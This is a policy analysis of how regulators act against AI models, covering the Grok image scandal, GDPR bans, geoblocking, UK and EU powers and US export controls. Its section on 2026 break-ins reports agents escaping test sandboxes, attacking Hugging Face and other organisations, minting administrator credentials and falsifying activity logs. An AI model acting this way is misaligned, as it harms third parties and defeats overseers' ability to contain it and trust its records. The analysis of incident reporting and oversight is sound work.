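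On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through the Grok account on X to paying subscribers. About five days later it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Booth (2026), in *Starmer to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots after Grok scandal*, reported that X had stopped Grok from making sexualised images of real people in the UK.

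The safeguards did not work reliably. In tests that Reuters published in early February, its reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues and warned it that the people shown had not agreed. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts.

### National blocks and two long investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed later that week. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported the first two blocks. All three countries restored access after receiving promises of better safeguards: the Philippines after about six days, Malaysia after 12 and Indonesia after 22. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

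X made its first round of changes a day before Indonesia acted, so the blocks can't have caused those. The blocks may have contributed to the second round, but by then Ofcom had also opened an investigation and several other governments were threatening to act, so the changes can't be attributed to any one country.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. In February and March its researchers tested X and Grok through their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom could pursue X for hosting illegal images, but it could not investigate xAI for creating the same images in the standalone Grok app, because images made there reach only the person who asked for them.

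In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that some accounts without an age check could access pornography on X under certain conditions, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

The Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Vergnolle points to a missing risk assessment, which may be the easiest breach to prove because the Commission wouldn't need to trace individual images. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far mentions Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate product, but that would be difficult to argue for the version that posts replies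 on X under its own account.

The Commission also has political reasons to be careful. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Act, over matters unrelated to Grok, including X's blue checkmarks. X challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A badly argued decision on Grok would face the same opposition. But Vergnolle fears that if the Commission can't act firmly over child abuse images, it will struggle even more in disputes over disinformation or addictive design.

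### Britain's plan to cover every chatbot

In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties", DW reported. Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act in April. A minister told MPs that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face action from Ofcom (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

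The Act doesn't impose that duty yet. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains that the Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", a term broad enough to include chatbots. On 8 December 2026, the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as tools that act for a user, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The standalone Grok app will therefore remain outside the duties on illegal content for at least a year after Ofcom identified the gap.

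Another part of the Crime and Policing Act could apply to models that no regulator can switch off. It creates offences of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made to generate child abuse images or fake intimate images. The definitions include a "thing" and "information in electronic form", which should cover a file of model weights. Someone who keeps a model adapted for this purpose on a home computer could be prosecuted even if the computer never connects to the internet. Police would still have to find the file, and the offences don't cover a general-purpose model that someone misuses.

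### The EU ban on nudification apps

The July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. As EU lawmakers described their agreement in May, it covers apps made for this purpose and systems that go on sale without reasonable safeguards against it. The maximum fine for breaking one of the AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

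The new ban fills a gap, because the Digital Services Act deals mainly with spreading content, while a private image generator can break the ban even if nobody posts the result. Vergnolle still asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old ones against X. Since xAI makes both Grok and the model behind it, the AI Office would handle a case against Grok and could order its withdrawal. Small anonymous apps will be harder to stop, because their operators can reappear under another name. Because the ban applies to AI systems, it may miss someone who publishes only the weights of an image model.

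### A ban on processing personal data

Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a national regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever people type, which often includes their names, health problems and complaints about their employers. A ban on processing Italian users' data, for example, is therefore almost the same as a ban on the chatbot in Italy. The regulator doesn't need a court's permission, and the company can appeal afterwards.

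Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's data, had not told them about it, gave false information about some of them and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. On 11 April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI had:

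- published a fuller explanation of how it uses personal data in training
- given Europeans a form for objecting to that use
- let people ask it to erase false information about them
- asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent

OpenAI changed its website and forms but didn't have to retrain the model. In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, also announced a €15 million fine. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT returned to Italy.

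Italy would find it harder to repeat this against OpenAI. In 2023 the company had no office in the EU that was responsible for the data, so any national regulator could act alone. Since February 2024 its Irish subsidiary has been responsible, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead regulator. Regulators in other countries can still take urgent measures on their own territory for no more than three months.

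Data protection law can affect how a model is trained as well as how it is used. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. Two days later X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected that summer, and in September it made that commitment permanent. In February 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation of X and xAI that also covers Grok's development, including whether the companies processed personal data lawfully.

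### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek. The regulator sent questions to the Chinese company on 28 January 2025, days after the chatbot became popular. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

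DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's privacy regulator, suspending new downloads of its app on the regulator's advice on 15 February 2025. Existing users could still use the app, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in China without their consent, and advised DeepSeek to delete those prompts. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training.

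In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner combined data protection and online safety law against the DeepSeek app. She reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act because it transferred Germans' data to China. Platforms must review an app after such a report, but they decide whether to remove it.

Like the bans on official devices, these actions dealt with where the data went. They didn't affect DeepSeek's published weights or what the model could do.

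### Could a regulator order a model's deletion?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a regulator may order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase the data. If that isn't enough, the regulator may order it to erase the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission has obtained similar deletions through settlements. An order to erase a model could permanently remove a hosted frontier model, though no European regulator has issued one against such a model.

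European courts have been reluctant to stop training, which would help a developer that challenged such an order. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest and had given people a way to object. Other courts could disagree, but a regulator would have to explain why deletion was proportionate when judges in a similar case had accepted a milder remedy.

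### How long the actions took

| Action | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT, 2023 | Offline for 28 days | Better notices, a right to object and an age question |
| Italy against DeepSeek, 2025 | Ban two days after the first questions, with no end date | The app left Italian stores |
| South Korea against DeepSeek, 2025 | No new downloads for 72 days | New privacy terms and choices for users |
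| Three Asian countries against Grok, 2026 | Blocked for about 6, 12 and 22 days | Promises of safeguards |
| Ofcom against X, 2026 | Open for 327 days by 5 December | X fixed an age check; no decision |
| European Commission against X, 2026 | Open for 313 days by 5 December | No decision |

The regulators that moved quickly could act before the legal arguments were settled, and the changes they wanted were easy to make. OpenAI needed a few weeks to write notices and add forms. Ofcom and the Commission, by contrast, are trying to prove that a large company broke a complicated law, and they expect to defend the result in court. Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months.

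A regulator that can order temporary measures can protect the public even when its procedures are slow. The Commission has this power, and Ofcom wants a similar one. In the Grok case, a temporary order could have required xAI to turn off the editing of real people's photographs during the investigation while leaving almost all of Grok's other functions available.

### Dangerous abilities

Italy's 2023 order cut many Italian users off from GPT-4, one of the most capable models of its time, 16 days after OpenAI released it to paying ChatGPT users. The Garante was not examining whether GPT-4 could help someone write malicious software, and the same model returned four weeks later with a better privacy notice. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4, stayed available in Italy throughout.

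Extending Britain's law to every chatbot will probably help only a little with such dangers. The new power covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit "priority offences", the crimes that services must work hardest to prevent. These include terrorism, so a provider might have to consider whether its chatbot could help a terrorist make a weapon. They don't include computer hacking, so even under the extended Act, Ofcom would have had little to investigate when Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5 that led the US government to act in June 2026.

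The Digital Services Act comes closer, because ChatGPT's risk assessment must cover public security. If ChatGPT's search function combined scattered instructions for making a pathogen into one clear answer, the Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI to fix that. The Commission would have a weaker case for asking OpenAI to act if a user pasted in a company's code and asked for its security flaws, since ChatGPT might answer without searching.

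The nudification ban may offer legislators a better starting point. It targets something an AI system can do and applies before anyone shares the result. As lawmakers described it, providers of general tools are expected to take reasonable precautions. A similar ban could cover help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, but enforcing it would be much harder. Testing for those dangers takes far longer than testing an image generator, which an inspector can do in an afternoon with a few photographs.

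## What countries that rely on foreign models can do

A court in London can fine an American developer's British office or have internet companies block its website, but it can't switch off a server in Virginia. Most countries are in this position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, notes that companies headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A foreign developer that objects to an order can usually close its service in that country and keep operating elsewhere.

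A country can reduce some dangers by closing its market to a model. If a chatbot gives British teenagers harmful advice, most of them will stop receiving it once the provider blocks British users. But if a model is good at breaking into computers, a criminal abroad can still use it against a British hospital.

### Britain's testers and emergency laws

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models before release. The AI minister told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Developers give it access voluntarily. The committee points out that because AISI is not a regulator, it has no guarantee that it will get access to a new model, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about the risk. The committee found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's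 deployment.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad, which suggests that the decision wasn't entirely its own. By 12 October AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan told companies that if they can't adequately control the risks, "do not release the system", but he had no power to make them comply.

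A legal right to test models would solve only part of this problem. If Parliament required a developer to give AISI its model, but the US Commerce Department required a licence to give that model to foreigners, a developer without the licence couldn't obey both governments. It would probably rather leave the British market than risk prosecution at home. Companies may also talk less openly to testers who can punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

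Britain's existing security laws don't fill the gap. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo deals that give someone control of a company or an asset, including software. In July 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could also stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI laboratory or its model weights. But a developer that launches its own model isn't acquiring anything, so the Act doesn't cover an ordinary release.

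The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting communications or health services, ministers can make regulations as powerful as an Act of Parliament. They could order internet companies to block a model and hospitals to disconnect it. The emergency must be under way or about to happen, other laws must be too slow or too weak, and the measures must be proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A spreading cyberattack by AI agents would probably qualify, but a worrying test result probably wouldn't, because nobody could show that the damage was about to occur. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the Covid pandemic.

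The UK government is seeking more suitable powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their suppliers. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* records the minister's explanation that Part 4 would let ministers issue national security directions. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. The opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the amendment would reach developers anywhere in the world. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier", and officials could inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

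On Smith's reading, even a Chinese developer that had only published its weights could become a critical supplier because a British company built on them. Collecting a fine from that developer would be harder. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the power would also take time to take effect.

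*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for an emergency "kill switch" in September. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the cyber bill would let ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems they use, in an AI emergency. This would be useful against a model running in Britain, but ministers would still need the developer's cooperation or a network block to deal with one running abroad, for example in Virginia.

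### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry.

A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won or a daily average of at least a million Korean users. This gives officials someone in the country to question and send orders to.

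The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the Act. It has no general power to forbid the release of a dangerous model that complies with the Act. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is roughly 30,000 times higher. A company might obey the ministry to protect its reputation or its Korean contracts, but probably not to avoid the fine. South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more in 2025, when DeepSeek followed its advice to suspend downloads.

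### Publicity in Japan and blocking in India

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI, give companies guidance and publish what it finds. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no fines and sets no other penalty for refusing.

Japanese officials relied on this kind of pressure in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office asked X to improve Grok's safeguards against sexualised images. A company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries has good reason to avoid public criticism from the government, but a developer that has no Japanese customers or has simply published its weights has little to lose from it.

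India can act much more forcefully. Section 69A of its Information Technology Act lets the central government order internet companies to block public access to online information on grounds such as national security and public order. In an emergency, it can do so before hearing from those affected. A company that disobeys risks a fine, and those responsible risk up to seven years in prison, which is a serious threat if the company has staff in India. India used section 69A in June 2020 to block 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

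Section 69A lets the Indian government block access, but India has no equivalent law for approving models. On 1 March 2024 the technology ministry tried to create an approval rule by telling platforms, in an advisory, to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory came shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot gave an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that angered ministers. Start-ups protested, and a minister replied that the requirement was aimed at large platforms. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could create a permit system by advisory. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that kept the first one's provision for warning labels but dropped the permission requirement.

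India has since focused on regulating content. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended using existing laws, and rules in force since February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic media and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Neither the guidelines nor the rules created a system for approving models before release.

### What other countries lost in June 2026

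The American export order against Anthropic affected allies as much as rivals. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries the order covered, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

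Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that far fewer organisations lost Mythos 5, which had about 50 users under its trusted access programme. But these users were defending computer systems, and Axios described allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted". Foreign defenders who weren't on Commerce's approved list didn't get the model back until 30 June.

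Some of the roughly 200 organisations with an earlier version, Mythos Preview, kept their access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Lutnick's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an organisation's access depended on which version it had been using.

Official testers had no special protection either, since the order on its face covered even a foreign government's laboratory. The EU agency ENISA needed months of talks before it could start testing Mythos 5 in September, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. European regulators have had to assess the danger of some models without being able to use them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

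Foreign politicians mostly responded by calling for models of their own. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needs technological sovereignty, according to New Space Economy's *Why does the Anthropic restriction make sovereign AI harder to ignore?* (2026). *Dependence Day*, by France's advisory council on AI (the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), found that American policy now closely resembles China's because the state asserts control over the technology in both countries.

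Replacing American models would take years. Nolan cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A Commission proposal from early June aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but under its purchasing rules only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather see Europe develop smaller, more efficient models than try to match American ones. Smaller models would be enough for many office tasks, though probably not for defending networks against attackers who have a frontier model.

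Open-weight models, the most capable of which are largely Chinese, are a quicker alternative. No foreign government can switch off a copy on a hospital's own server, so the June order may have encouraged other countries to adopt the kind of model that governments find hardest to control.

### Whether anyone abroad could sue

Foreign customers had little chance of getting compensation from Anthropic. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) explains that most contracts with AI providers contain broad clauses that let the provider suspend access to comply with the law. A customer might recover fees for a service it didn't get, but probably not the cost of the disruption.

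Suing the US government would have been harder still. Sovereign immunity generally protects governments from being sued in other countries' courts over their official acts. In an American court, a foreign company can argue that Commerce exceeded its powers under the statute, but that claim is hard to win, as Changji Esquel's failure shows. Constitutional claims are even weaker, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The customer that did sue over the June order, Legion LegalTech, was based in California.

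Governments could in theory complain to the World Trade Organization, but its rules on services contain an exception for essential security interests, and a case takes years, far longer than the June controls lasted. The organisation has also lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so the losing country can leave a dispute unresolved by appealing. Diplomacy was the only realistic remedy, and there is no public evidence that foreign protests persuaded Lutnick to lift the controls.

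### How geographic blocking works

A state blocks a service by ordering local internet companies not to carry traffic to it. A provider that wants to leave a country refuses requests that come from there, usually combining several checks to identify them.

| What the provider checks | How the check works | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | A database links the address to a country | A virtual private network (VPN) supplies an address elsewhere |
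| Phone number | The provider texts a code to new users | They rent a foreign number |
| Payment card | The card number identifies the issuing bank's country | They pay a reseller |
| Ownership | A business customer declares who owns it | They buy through a company that hides the owner |

A VPN also often defeats a state's block, because the local internet company sees only a connection to the VPN. Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT provided some evidence of how quickly people adapt. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky examined the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for evading blocks rose.

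Like a ban on published weights, a geographic block works better on companies than on individuals, because a bank can't easily run its customer service through a hidden connection that breaks the provider's terms.

### When a provider stays away

Providers sometimes withhold a model before any regulator acts. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, but the Commission couldn't enforce the Act's rules on models during that period.

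The delays rarely affected the most capable model available. Britain never waited for the model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could use it through the API from the start. OpenAI's video generator Sora, which Fortune (2025) described as a casualty of European rules, reached the EU and Britain less than three months after its American launch.

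Smith uses GovAI's 7% figure to warn that regulation is already delaying British access. The trend weakens that argument, because GovAI found no delays for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be the bigger obstacle to European access.

Withholding a model from a region works badly once its weights are published. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but anyone there can find a copy, so the licence mainly deters cautious companies.

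A regulator also loses influence when a provider stays out of the country's market, because it has no local service to suspend or local revenue to threaten. Its officials may also find it harder to get the model for testing. If the main risk comes from abroad, the country may still be exposed to it and be unable to use the model to defend itself.

### Large markets and small ones

A developer will normally follow a country's rules if the market is worth more than the cost of complying. For example, a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue might earn $8 billion of it in the EU and $40 million in a small country. If each required a separate safety assessment costing $50 million a year, the developer would pay for the EU's assessment but would lose money by paying for the small country's.

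Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required big platforms to pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. News was worth less to Meta's business than to Google's search engine, so a country's leverage depends on the product as well as the number of customers.

A large market makes it likely that a company will eventually comply and come back, but it doesn't guarantee early access. In GovAI's data, the EU had more delays than Britain despite its much larger market. GovAI attributes the difference to stricter enforcement and slower guidance on data protection. A small country can improve its chances by accepting tests that developers already carry out for the EU, so that its rules add almost no cost.

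Some countries have leverage that doesn't depend on their customers. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Restricting those exports could slow the training of future models, but it wouldn't stop a model already in use and would invite retaliation. Even the EU is cautious about provoking Washington. The economist Cristina Caffarra, quoted by Nolan, called the EU's June sovereignty package "very feeble" and said American pressure had led the Commission to weaken the rules on buying European technology.

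Smaller countries could also act together. After the shutdown, the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain can secure during its G20 presidency in 2027. If such a group required the same tests for access to all its markets, leaving would be much more expensive for a developer. The members would first have to agree on the tests, and Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, finds that the British government is struggling to agree internally on how far its rules should go.

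## Training and internal use before any release

Even a developer's own government has few powers over a model that only the developer's staff use. Most of the laws described so far apply only when a company supplies something to someone else. China's filing rules exclude services that aren't offered to the public. Product safety law covers only products that people can buy or use, and Britain's Online Safety Act covers only services with users. Export controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person.

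Export controls come closest to covering internal use, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. Lutnick's June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar order about an unreleased model could disrupt a laboratory's work, though the American staff could carry on. The deemed export argument would be stronger for employees who can see the weights or source code than for ordinary users. The Defense Production Act, while it remains in force, lets the government demand information about a model in training but doesn't clearly let it stop the training.

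### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, about 1,200 agents got past the controls that separated them from the internet and from each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Some falsified the records of their activity.

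OpenAI attributes the attack to the agents' attempts to complete the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their environment for weaknesses. In a separate test, another internal model found signing keys left over from earlier agents' work and used them to create a new administrator credential.

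An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic reported that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. LawAI counts four such cases that Anthropic has disclosed, and adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May.

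| Incident | Had the developer released the model? | Who had to be told? | Could a regulator have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | One model during the incident; the main one never | The EU's AI Office, on the Commission's reading of the law | No, the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules |
| Australian health portal | Unclear | Possibly the AI Office; Australia apparently had no AI reporting law | No clear power |
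| Anthropic's three organisations | Not in the EU at the time | Disputed | No clear power |

Even with the enforcement powers it gained in August, the European Commission would have needed to know about the agents before they attacked.

A victim can instead sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets someone harmed by unauthorised access seek damages and an injunction. A judge could therefore order a developer to keep its agents off the victim's systems. LawAI thinks the Act arguably covers these incidents, but the victim would face difficult questions about intent, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The victim also has to find out who is responsible, which may take longer than the attack.

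Other cases concern past conduct. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Either case could lead to limits on future tests, but neither could have prevented the break-ins.

### Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model

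The argument against applying the EU's AI Act starts with Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said that treating an agent's escape as putting the agent into service was "a bit of a stretch".

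A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator should care, but an escape doesn't fit the Act's wording well. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in a commercial activity, and OpenAI didn't supply its agents to Hugging Face.

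The argument that the Act applies is stronger for models that staff use in their ordinary work. Suppose a company gives 3,000 employees in San Francisco and 40 in Dublin a coding assistant built on a model it never intends to sell. The Act covers putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Dublin employees' use could therefore bring the assistant within the Act. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into a system that it puts into service. On this reading, the exclusion for testing ends when staff start using the assistant.

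Recital 97 has an exception for a model used only in internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In 2024, the European Commission read this to mean that the exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Its 2025 guidelines also list use for internal processes among the ways of placing a model on the market.

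The main difficulty is that a recital can't create a duty the articles don't contain. Article 2 applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, but to models only once it places them on the market. Pistillo acknowledges that treating internal use as placing on the market would remove most of the difference between that term and putting into service. Recital 97 itself excludes models used solely for research before they reach the market. A model that only runs experiments might qualify for that exclusion, but one that writes the code for a company's paid services probably wouldn't.

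Withdrawing the assistant from Dublin would largely remove the argument that the Act applies because the assistant is used in the EU. But the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the assistant's work to the Dublin office might still be enough for the Act to apply. A developer could avoid the Act by keeping both the model and its output out of Europe, though this would put its European staff at some disadvantage.

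OpenAI's case is easier for the Commission because OpenAI released one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July. This was after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The release could count from 26 June if any of the roughly 20 companies in the limited launch used Sol in the EU. Some lawyers cited by LawAI argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, though the Commission can't enforce this until the launch.

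The notification rule supports that view, because a provider may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before training ends. The drafters must therefore have expected some duties to begin before release. But the rule doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that the company never plans to release. A company that believes such a model is outside the Act will have no reason to notify the Commission, which may never learn that the model exists.

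The Commission is now asking OpenAI and Anthropic where in the EU their incidents had effects, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the Commission's plans, that it could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. At least against OpenAI, that case would be sounder than one based on the escape alone, because the Commission could tie the failure to a model the company was about to sell.

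### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software company fits none of these well. LawAI notes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

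The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has a similar rule and gives its signatories five days to make a first report of such a breach. Neither document binds a court.

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies told EU officials about their incidents. But OpenAI failed to report the May incident, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach.

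LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the missing reports. It argues that a report about Sol had to include the internal model because that model did most of the damage. This argument applies only when a released model is involved. If the internal model had attacked Hugging Face without Sol, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that it didn't have to report the attack.

LawAI proposes extending the duty to any internal model with a substantial effect in the EU, and perhaps protecting companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. This protection would make sense for near misses, which regulators would otherwise rarely hear about. It is harder to justify when a company has ignored repeated warnings, because reporting would then let it escape penalties for its carelessness.

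### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws address internal use more explicitly than the AI Act does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both apply their main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

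| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Confidential summary of risk assessments, normally every quarter | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

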